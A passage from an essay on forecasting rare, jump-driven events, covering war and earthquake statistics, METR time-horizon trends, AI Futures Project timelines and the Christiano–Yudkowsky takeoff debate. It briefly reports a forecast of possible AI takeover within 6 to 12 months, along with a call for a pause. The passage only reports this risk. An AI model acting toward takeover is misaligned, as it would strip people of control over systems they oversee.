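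The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how much uncertainty can remain even with a worldwide database. They killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest terrorist event. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, put the probability of at least one attack of that size since 1968 at 11–35%, a threefold range. They point out that because large events are few, the observed distribution fluctuates most at its top, where a forecaster needs accuracy. Forecasting transformative AI would mean extrapolating to a jump that, unlike an attack of this size, has never happened.

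### What finer measurement can fix

Models without jumps have their own estimation problem, although it is milder. A diffusion has a drift and a volatility, and a forecaster learns about them at very different speeds. Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, worked this out for share prices. Suppose we observe a score for h years. The natural estimate of its drift is the total change divided by h:

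estimated drift = (X_h − X_0)/h

Readings between the start and end of a record don't improve the estimate of drift, because the intermediate changes simply add up to the total change. The standard error of that estimate is σ/√h, where σ is the volatility and h is the length of the record, so halving it takes a record four times as long. Extra readings do improve the estimate of volatility, because each one adds another squared change to average. With n readings, the relative error of the estimated variance is about √(2/n), however short the period they cover.

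The table below shows the errors for the running example, which has a drift of 1 unit a year and a volatility of 1. The third column gives the mean wait to cross a gap of 10 units if the true drift is within two standard errors of 1.

| Length of record | Standard error of the drift | Implied mean wait | Error of the variance, yearly readings | Error of the variance, daily readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
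| 10 years | 0.32 | 6 to 27 years | 45% | 2.3% |
| 40 years | 0.16 | 8 to 15 years | 22% | 1.2% |
| 100 years | 0.10 | 8 to 13 years | 14% | 0.7% |

Measuring the score daily instead of yearly makes the variance estimate about nineteen times more accurate, according to Merton, but does not improve the drift estimate. Forecasts from smooth models are therefore limited too. After ten years of perfect daily measurement, a forecaster who knew that the score was a diffusion would still not know whether to expect a wait of 6 years or 27.

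For example, Merton had 52 years of US stock returns, from 1926 to 1978, with a volatility of 20.4% a year and an average return of about 8% a year above Treasury bills. The formula gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 14%. Reducing the error to one point would take more than 400 years of data, and few people would expect the true average to stay the same for that long. In one of his models, dropping three years from a 16-year record cut the estimated effect of risk on investors' returns by 76%.

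Finer sampling also has a practical limit. Some shares in an index have not traded for hours when the market closes, so the closing value partly reflects old prices. Merton found that this made the variance estimated from daily changes about 40% too low, and he corrected for it.

With a diffusion, the forecaster at least knows roughly how wrong the estimated drift could be, because the volatility is easy to learn. The forecaster can't judge the error this way if the score rises by 10 units about once a decade and otherwise stands still. There is a 37% chance of no jump in ten years, and the forecaster would then estimate both the drift and the volatility as zero, even with daily readings.

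### Jumps hidden in the data and jumps missing from it

A record can also contain a jump that no one notices because the readings are too far apart. Over an interval of length Δ, a diffusion with volatility σ typically moves by σ√Δ, which shrinks as the interval shortens, while a jump keeps its full size. With an annual volatility of 1, a jump of 0.5 units is half of a typical yearly movement, so yearly readings would hide it. The same jump is 1.7 times a typical monthly movement and nearly ten times a typical daily one, so it would stand out clearly in daily readings.

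An observer can also test for jumps without picking out individual ones, by comparing two sums. The first is the sum of squared changes, which measures the variance from diffusion plus the squares of the jumps. For the second, the observer multiplies the absolute size of each change by that of the next, adds up the products and scales the total by π/2. This measures almost only the diffusion variance, because a large jump is multiplied by ordinary neighbouring changes instead of by itself. In a year of daily readings with a volatility of 1 and no jumps, both sums are about 1. One jump of 0.5 raises the first to about 1.25 and the second to about 1.07.

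These methods need frequent, accurate readings. If a laboratory tests its systems only when it releases them, a gain between two releases could be one jump or many small improvements. Jumps that are too small to show up in frequent readings rarely affect the crossing date. A jump large enough to change the forecast would be obvious if it happened, but the record may not contain one yet.

Economists call this the peso problem. From 1954 to 1976 the Mexican government held the peso at 12.5 to the US dollar. Peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, so for years holding pesos instead of dollars looked like a free gain. In 1976 the government gave up the fixed rate, and the peso lost much of its value.

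Suppose the peso deposit pays an extra 4 percentage points of interest a year, and each year brings a 10% chance of a 40% devaluation. The expected loss of 4 points a year cancels the extra interest. But 35% of ten-year records contain no devaluation, and in each of them the peso deposit appears to earn 4 points a year more at no risk. An investor who studied daily exchange rates over those ten years would learn nothing further, since the rate never moved.

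A forecaster of AI could make the same mistake in the opposite direction, by missing upward jumps. The score described earlier drifts up by 0.9 units a year and has a 1% chance each year of jumping 10 units. About half of all 70-year records contain no jump, and the score in them rises in a straight line. Anyone who fitted a model to such a record would choose pure drift, which fits without error but leaves out the 5% chance of an early crossing.

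### A forecast from five intervals

In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) forecast a threshold crossing with much better data than most forecasters have. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had occurred on the Parkfield section of the San Andreas fault in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The intervals of 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years averaged 21.9 years. The last few earthquakes were also very similar. In both 1934 and 1966, for example, a magnitude 5.1 foreshock preceded the main shock by 17 minutes.

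Their model treated the time of the next earthquake as a hitting time with almost pure drift. Movement of the surrounding fault loads the section at a constant rate of 2.8 cm a year, and each earthquake releases about 60 cm of slip, so the stress should return to the failure level in about 21 years. In the model, an outside disturbance could set off an earthquake early, but no earthquake could come late.

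The 1934 earthquake came a decade too early for this pattern. Bakun and Lindh suggested that a magnitude 5 foreshock had triggered it about 55 hours later, and they noted that the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 are twice the mean interval. They therefore left 1934 out of their regression and forecast the next earthquake for 1988.0 ± 5.2 years, at 95% confidence.

The next Parkfield earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 38 years after the previous one. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, call the prediction unsuccessful and argue that it rested largely on selected data that may be biased. If we include the 1934 earthquake, keeping all five intervals, and assume that the intervals follow a bell curve, the standard formula for predicting the next one gives 1988 ± 22 years, a range that includes 2004. Bakun and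 Lindh had a physical reason for leaving out 1934, but doing so made the window about four times narrower and accounted for most of the forecast's apparent precision.

According to Jackson and Kagan, a simple null hypothesis was enough to expect the 2004 earthquake. The evidence for regularity was weak, as a model in which earthquakes occur at random, at a constant average rate of one every 21.9 years, illustrates. At that rate, there is a 17% chance of waiting more than 38 years. The chance of an earthquake between the forecast's publication and early 1993 is only about 29%, compared with the 95% confidence attached to the original window.

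The earthquake also differed from its predecessors. The CISN, California's earthquake monitoring network, reports that it broke the fault from southeast to northwest, opposite to the 1922, 1934 and 1966 shocks, and had no foreshocks. A dense network of instruments was already in place, but Michael, Murray and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, found no obvious precursors in the data and concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable. At Parkfield, a plausible mechanism, five past intervals and close observation of the fault were not enough to forecast the date.

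### Whether the rate has changed

A rate may itself change, and a change is harder to detect than the rate is to estimate. Suppose that 5 jumps came in the first half of a record and 10 in the second. If the rate had stayed constant, a second half with at least 10 of the 15 would still have a probability of 15%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% level, we would need roughly 55 jumps in total. (This assumes that the doubling happens all at once. Steady acceleration is a separate problem.)

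Political scientists have a long-running dispute of this kind about war. There have been relatively few large wars between states since 1945, a pattern some of them call the long peace. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) examines whether the risk had fallen or the world had been lucky. The data cover 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The dates and sizes of the wars are consistent with a model, first proposed by Lewis Fry Richardson, in which wars start at a constant rate and the sizes of the larger ones follow an unchanging power law. Clauset gives a shorter account of the study in a book chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

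Clauset counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter by size. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, ten of which began in 1914 or later, but only five from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated histories in which each war kept its starting date but had its size drawn at random from the 95 actual sizes. In 62% of them, some period of at least 64 years had five or fewer large wars. In 11%, some period of 27 years had ten or more, as 1914–1939 did. Both the cluster of large wars and the calmer period after it could therefore have occurred without any change in the risk of war.

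The 62% figure counts a quiet period wherever it falls in the record. People who believe in the long peace have independent reasons to look for a change after 1945, so it is fairer to test their claim with that date fixed. If the rate of large wars was constant, the chance that five or fewer of the 24 fell in the last 64 of the 181 years is about 10%. This is stronger evidence of a change, but it is still not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the people who chose 1945 already knew how violent the preceding decades had been.

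Clauset next extended the post-war pattern of one large war every 12.8 years into the future, until 95% of his simulations had more large wars than the extended record. His models put this point another 100 to 140 years away. Even with no large war after 2003, the evidence of a lower risk would become significant only a few decades sooner. As he says, this doesn't mean that the risk is unchanged. It could have fallen modestly, and more than half a century of data would not be enough to detect it.

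The size of the largest wars is just as uncertain. Clauset estimates a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years. His fitted exponent, based on the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, is 0.53 in the notation used above, with a standard error of 0.07. Raising only the exponent by two standard errors reduces the 100-year chance to about 14%, while lowering it by the same amount increases the chance to about 74%.

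Other researchers have found changes that Clauset did not. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for dates at which the distribution of war sizes shifted, without choosing any date in advance. They first tested the available methods on artificial power-law data, with 600 observations and a single change in the exponent halfway through. Most methods found the wrong number of changes. One of the most successful assumed at most one change, but only 20% of the changes it detected were within eight observations of the true one.

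They therefore combined two criteria and placed most confidence in changes that satisfied both. In the actual data they found changes around 1910 and 1950, and possible changes around the 1830s and 1994. The result supports the long peace but doesn't directly contradict Clauset. Fagan and colleagues included civil wars and other conflicts besides those between states, and they used the dates only to put the wars in order, so they tested for changes in the size of wars, not their frequency. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) also finds some evidence that the risk of dying in battle has declined since 1947. An earlier analysis that Fagan and colleagues review puts the most likely change in 1965.

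Even with nearly two centuries of data, researchers therefore disagree about whether anything changed, and when. Civil wars are about three times as numerous as wars between states, so including them would enlarge the sample, but Clauset left them out because they have different causes and tend to be smaller. An AI forecaster faces the same choice between a small, relevant sample and a larger one that includes jumps in other technologies, whose relevance is doubtful.

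A better model might help more than a longer list of events. In the Nautilus interview *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset said that the 100 to 140 years apply to someone who looks only at how often wars occur and how severe they are. The wait might be shorter for someone who also knows where countries fought, who took part and why. At Parkfield, though, seismologists used their knowledge of the mechanism to narrow the forecast window, and the date they forecast was wrong.

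## The view that many small steps make the date predictable

Gradualists think AI forecasters are better placed than the seismologists at Parkfield. They think AI advances by so many small steps that overall progress is regular, even though each step is irregular. A forecaster could then measure the trend and extend it to the required level to estimate when AI will reach it.

### Why crowded fields should have few big leaps left

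In the 2021 discussion, Christiano based this view on two beliefs. He considered it a strong empirical fact about technology that achieving anything valuable usually takes a lot of work, so a small idea rarely has a big effect by itself. He also believed, a little less firmly, that larger rewards draw more people to a problem. If many people have already searched a field for improvements, they have probably found the easy ones, and doing much better will take many more contributions. Christiano thought this pattern was extremely strong in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors.

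The Wright brothers built the first working aeroplane with only a bicycle shop behind them, which looks like a counterexample. Christiano replied that their aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and that this was closely related to why so few people were working on the problem. An industry grew up around aircraft as they improved. By analogy, the first AI systems with some new ability should be poor prototypes, and should have large effects on the world only after heavy investment.

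Yudkowsky agreed that many inventions took a lot of work but thought the conclusion needed further premises. In his view, Christiano had to assume, for example, that the decisive system would cost $100 billion, that several parties would spend $10 billion first, and that the $10 billion would already buy much of the benefit. Yudkowsky also doubted that core research teams gain much from growing beyond about 50 people. The premise about early benefits now looks right for AI. Anthropic's systems still need human engineers, but its annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year into the $10 billion range, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Large early revenues do not rule out a later leap.

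Rohin Shah, another participant, defended using evidence from unrelated technologies. He argued that if discoveries in many fields rarely have an immediate impact, there is probably a common reason, even if nobody has identified it. He would expect the pattern to hold for AI too, unless something specific set AI apart. If one technology in 20 had made a sudden large impact, he would start from a probability of about 5% for AI, though people disagree about the actual frequency. He would raise that figure if general intelligence were different in kind from what neural networks already do, but he saw little reason to think so.

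The crossing time is more predictable when it depends on many independent steps, because their random delays average out. If jumps are equal in size and arrive at a constant rate, and the mean wait until the crossing is 28 months, the standard deviation of the crossing time is 28 months when one jump is enough, 11 months when it takes seven and about 3 months when it takes 70. Christiano is in effect arguing that the number of jumps is large. A large number improves predictability less if the steps depend on one another. For instance, if every laboratory buys chips from the same few factories, a shortage slows them all at once, and the delay does not average out however many laboratories there are.

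Small steps can still add up quickly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger TheZvi reports that by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and was calling for a pause.

### From a growth rate to a date

The trend that gradualist forecasters have used most comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI models and rates each task by how long the people take. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, and the threshold requires a horizon of H*, the wait is

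T = d · log₂(H*/H₀)

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in March 2026 and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more. If the threshold is a working year of 2,000 hours, that is 125 times 16 hours, or about seven doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months over 2019–2025, and several later estimates are close to four months.

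| Required horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait at 89 days each | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| 3 working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 25 months | 34 months | 60 months |

Counting from March 2026, the model would reach a horizon of one working year in November 2027, July 2028 or April 2030, depending on the doubling time.

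Random fluctuation matters less here than the choice of rate. If the number of doublings is modelled as a diffusion with a drift of three a year (one every four months) and a volatility of one doubling a year, the inverse Gaussian formula gives a crossing time with a standard deviation of six months. The choice among the three doubling times moves the date by up to 29 months. More data would normally narrow such a range, but the seven-month figure already uses the longer record, and the rate it measures may no longer apply.

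### How long the horizon is now

The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, and METR considers anything above it unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

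METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but progress there may not carry over to work such as choosing a research direction.

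A model's horizon therefore depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on software tasks with easily checked results at about 20 times its length on METR's suite, though the author had expected a factor of four. On randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. At four months per doubling, a factor of 20 corresponds to 17 months of progress, and a factor of two or three to four to six months. Two forecasters who agree on everything else could therefore be almost two years apart if one starts from the easy-to-check tasks and the other from ordinary company work.

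If these ratios stayed fixed, they would shift the date without changing the growth rate. Redwood's author doesn't see the gap between METR's tasks and company work growing rapidly, but Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. He finds that the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. If he is right, a forecaster whose threshold requires AI to do real research should use a longer doubling time as well as a lower starting point. However, four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate.

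A test by Epoch AI also suggests that benchmark scores overstate how close the threshold is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### The AI Futures Model

These calculations use a guess for the required horizon and assume a constant growth rate. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead simulates what drives the growth rate. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can do all of a leading AI company's coding. The forecasters also define it as an AI good enough that the company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Most definitions of transformative AI are broader, but the forecasters expect an automated coder to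 speed up the research that leads to transformative AI.

The state in this model includes the company's computing power, its human researchers and the quality of its software. The forecasters combine computing power and software into "effective compute", the amount of training computation that would have produced the same capability without the software improvements. They originally extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. They then simulated the crossing date as in the coin-toss example, but varied the parameter values from path to path.

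A straight extrapolation of METR's trend leaves out several effects that the model includes. Growth in computing power or investment may slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy or money, which would bend the trend downwards. AI systems that help with AI research would bend it upwards. Even without that help, the horizon may grow faster than exponentially because of how it is defined.

Some of the parameters come from data, but the forecasters describe the rest as intuitive guesses. Each forecaster also adjusts the output for what the model leaves out. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. A range that wide is compatible with a gradualist model because it mostly reflects uncertainty about the parameters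 and the model itself.

Since August 2026, the forecasts have also assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The dates therefore don't include any delay from regulation or a voluntary pause, and anyone who expects such a delay would need to add it.

### From task length to coding speed

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the weaknesses of the time-horizon method "huge". They didn't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They therefore added two other measures, and each forecaster now assigns weights to the three.

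The measure they prefer is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If it doubles every d months, the wait from an uplift of U₀ to the required uplift U* is

T = d · log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the typical value in the full model, delays the arrival by only four months.

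The current uplift matters much more, and the evidence about it conflicts. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026, the average answer was 4. If Kokotajlo's other two estimates are right, the automated coder would arrive in September 2027 with a current uplift of 4, or in spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04.

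The growth rate comes largely from the same kind of survey. Anthropic's employees reported a rise in uplift from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The forecasters point out that this bias would inflate the growth rate if it increased over time, but would have little effect if it stayed constant. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

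For the other new measure, the forecasters fit the revenue of the leading AI company to Epoch's capabilities index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is about a year's progress. They extend this curve to the revenue they expect a company to have when it first builds an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, and the required revenue is again a guess.

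Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were fully independent, because he chose the parameters for all three himself, although he did so before calculating the results. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

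### How far the medians moved

The forecasts for the automated coder came closer in both of the year's first two updates. Brendan Halstead first gave his own in August.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

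The August distributions for the arrival of an automated coder are lopsided. Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050 and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. All three ranges start in the first half of 2027, and they differ mainly in how late they end. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, so he widened his range by lowering the figures to 60% and 80%.

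Between the start of the year and August, Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by about two years. If he had known the growth rate and the required level all along, only departures from the trend could have moved it. At four months per doubling, a two-year shift would take six more doublings than expected. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues had results from a few new models, which continued the faster trend since 2024, and revised their parameters. They reported no surprise as large as six extra doublings.

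For instance, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. (He used the horizon at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's 50%.) The cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months of progress. He also reduced his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, which shortens each remaining doubling by another month and a half. Both revisions may be sensible, but METR cannot measure the required horizon, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of it by two thirds because of one model.

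### The shape of the curve

Changes to the model have moved the forecasts even further. When the AI Futures Project replaced the timelines model behind *AI 2027* in December 2025, its dates for full coding automation shifted later by three to five years. The forecasters attributed most of this shift to better modeling of how AI speeds up research, and they said this improvement changed their views more than the new evidence had.

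Earlier in 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, had criticised the old model for its choice of growth curve and its sensitivity to assumptions. The curve in dispute was superexponential, which means that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. Then n doublings take

4 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months

Seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. However many doublings are required, the total never exceeds 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. The required horizon therefore has little influence on the predicted date. Raising it from 2,000 hours to 200,000 adds 10 months to the wait under this curve, compared with 27 months under exponential growth.

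The date instead depends on the 10% reduction in time from one doubling to the next, which is hard to estimate from data. If each doubling takes only 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months instead of 40, but the wait for the next three doublings differs by only about half a month. It is also unclear from the record whether each doubling is taking less time than the last. The fall in doubling time from seven months to 89 days could be part of a steady acceleration or a single change in 2024 from one exponential trend to another.

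The AI Futures Project still defends superexponential growth. It argues that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length, so that AI's time horizon will be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. This is a reason for the curve to bend at some point, but it doesn't determine when, and the bend might come well after the automated coder. The new model also lets users choose an exponential curve or a slower one. The forecasters largely accept the criticism that the predicted date is sensitive to this choice, and by August 2026 Lifland and colleagues were warning that different views about the curve can lead to "vastly different predictions". They prefer coding uplift partly because its date depends less on the curve.

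The old model gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. He moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for errors he could not identify, and later wrote that he was glad he had.

### How the forecasts have done

The project also compares events with *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, which follows one detailed path. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The forecasters grade the scenario by estimating how fast reality is moving relative to it. At 75% of the scenario's pace, for example, a development that the scenario places 15 months after its start would take 20 months.

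After grading their predictions for 2025, the forecasters estimated that progress was moving at roughly 65% of the pace they had predicted, which implied an automated coder in 2028. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which do not directly measure what AI can do in the real world. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what they had predicted. Revenue was at 80% of the predicted level, and one of the forecasters replied that it had since overtaken the prediction.

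In August the forecasters raised their estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because they had since dropped old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. They explained part of the shortfall in research speed-up by lowering their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. They counted the scenario's early-2026 chapter, on coding automation, as a success. They considered the mid-2026 chapter, in which China consolidates its AI projects and prioritizes computing power, more of a miss. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in a survey of public concerns.

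A result of 70–90% is respectable for a detailed scenario, but it is weaker evidence for the date of the automated coder, because most of the graded quantities were already rising smoothly in 2025 and the scenario's fastest acceleration was still to come.

Within three months of the August update, AI appeared to be speeding up progress much more than the forecasters' model had predicted. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a factor that high by November 2026 at less than 4%.

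All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This milestone is more demanding than the automated coder because it would make human researchers unnecessary as well as human coders. Kokotajlo had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Several of the new estimates still simply extrapolate a trend and do not allow for further acceleration. For example, extending the recent improvement in AI systems' research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027, while extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

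The surprise rests on evidence that outsiders cannot fully check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An acceleration near the bottom of METR's range would have been less surprising under the model. TheZvi agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. TheZvi also argues that forecasters should have made much of this revision months earlier, based on what the companies had already said.

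## The view that a few large discoveries set the date

The AI Futures Project extends trends in systems that already exist. On the rare-jump view, the date depends on when somebody finds an idea that those systems lack, and their trends are little help in predicting when that will happen. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, contrasted the two views in the 2021 discussion between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. As Soares understood him, Christiano thinks researchers already have nearly all the basic insights that AGI needs. On that view, AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was the counterpart of the Wright brothers' first flight, and the rest is slow improvement. Yudkowsky thinks large insights are still missing, and he expects rapid progress once somebody finds them.

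### The argument from mechanisms

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued that the impact of a first working system depends on how it works. He imagined an alien who tells people in 1800 that new physics will let their descendants build a bomb able to destroy a city. If those people wanted to know whether the first such bomb could also destroy the Earth, he thought the sizes of past ships and buildings would be almost worthless to them, and even rough physics would help far more. Likewise, he would estimate what the first AI with human-level scientific reasoning could do by asking what such reasoning makes possible, and would spend little or no time on how modest the effects of the first steam engine or telescope were.

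He based this on the precedent of human intelligence, not on AI being mysterious. He pointed out that humans are one kind of general intelligence and have already taken over the world. They do biochemistry and particle physics, although nothing in the environment they evolved in required either. He compared worrying about how rarely inventions have such effects to standing in a bookshop and doubting that it has your book because most shops don't sell books.

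Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objected that the same reasoning would support too many other predictions. If he gave a jump of this kind a probability above 5%, he didn't see how to avoid doing the same for many start-ups that promise to revolutionise an industry. Their plans also look plausible to the people involved and depend on facts about some physical domain. The investor Peter Thiel had backed several such companies, and Karnofsky thought none had come close to achieving its vision. The human precedent partly answers this objection, since a start-up with a new material usually has no comparable precedent. But it shows only that general intelligence is possible, and the first artificial version could still arrive by small steps.

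Bensinger's argument is therefore mainly about the size of the overshoot. To conclude that the date depends on a large jump, we also need a reason to think the last step is large, and Yudkowsky finds one in evolution.

In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10% of the human impact. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so only a modest number can separate the two species. Those few changes let people master many domains their ancestors never encountered, including all the ones needed to build a nuclear plant. Yudkowsky concludes that for some possible mind designs, a small change makes the mind much more general.

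Christiano's explanation is that natural selection did not optimize chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers do want useful systems, so they should find the intermediate designs that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky replied that this is a reason AI might develop differently, but not evidence that it will develop smoothly.

Part of this dispute depends on biology. In a later conversation with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra, who researched AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, asked what Yudkowsky would conclude if humans differed from chimpanzees mainly in brain size. He said that would be a very different world and would change his views on how AI takes off. Christiano thinks that size, or the number of neurons, is the main difference. Yudkowsky doubts it, because elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours, and large dinosaurs could have supported extra brain tissue more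 easily than our ancestors could. Christiano and Cotra answered that elephants have fewer synapses, and Cotra added that intelligence may not have been very important for survival. Nobody had a calculation of how fast brains should have grown under either theory, so the question remained open.

Yudkowsky also replied to Christiano's argument that a crowded field has few big discoveries left, saying that the crowd may be looking in slightly the wrong place. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with everyone trying to improve transport, and the first atomic pile was a small part of all military research. Similarly, companies could invest a trillion dollars in AI while one group spends a billion on the decisive approach before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it. He allowed that the decisive approach might lie exactly where everyone is investing, but thought this less typical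 of the history of technology.

### Why there may be no agreed warning

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there is no fire alarm for AGI. He based the comparison on an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it.

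Yudkowsky's explanation is that people try to look calm while they check whether others are worried, so everyone sees calm faces. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, because most alarms are false, but an alarm lets everyone leave without looking foolish. He expects signs of AGI to be like the smoke, in that people will be able to dispute them until somebody has a working AGI.

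One of his reasons is that people who don't know how to build something feel much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. If experts say "decades away" as often two years before an invention as fifty years before it, the statement is no evidence either way. A few famous mistakes show that experts sometimes miss an imminent discovery, but to establish that their long estimates are uninformative, we would also need to know how often those estimates were right.

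Yudkowsky also doubts that confident long-range forecasts come from any model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Most of them had just agreed that AGI was far off, but after a silence only two answered. One predicted that no system would reach 80% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50–60%, and a few months later researchers reported about 70%.

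He expects each breakthrough to leave forecasters as uncertain as before, because they still won't know how many more AGI needs. A simple model reproduces this. Suppose insights arrive once every four years on average, and each has a one-in-five chance of being the last one needed. The expected wait is 20 years at the start, and if AGI has not arrived after the first insight, or the tenth, the expected wait is still 20 years. But if insights came just as suddenly and researchers knew that AGI needed exactly five, the expected wait would fall from 20 years to 4 once they had found four.

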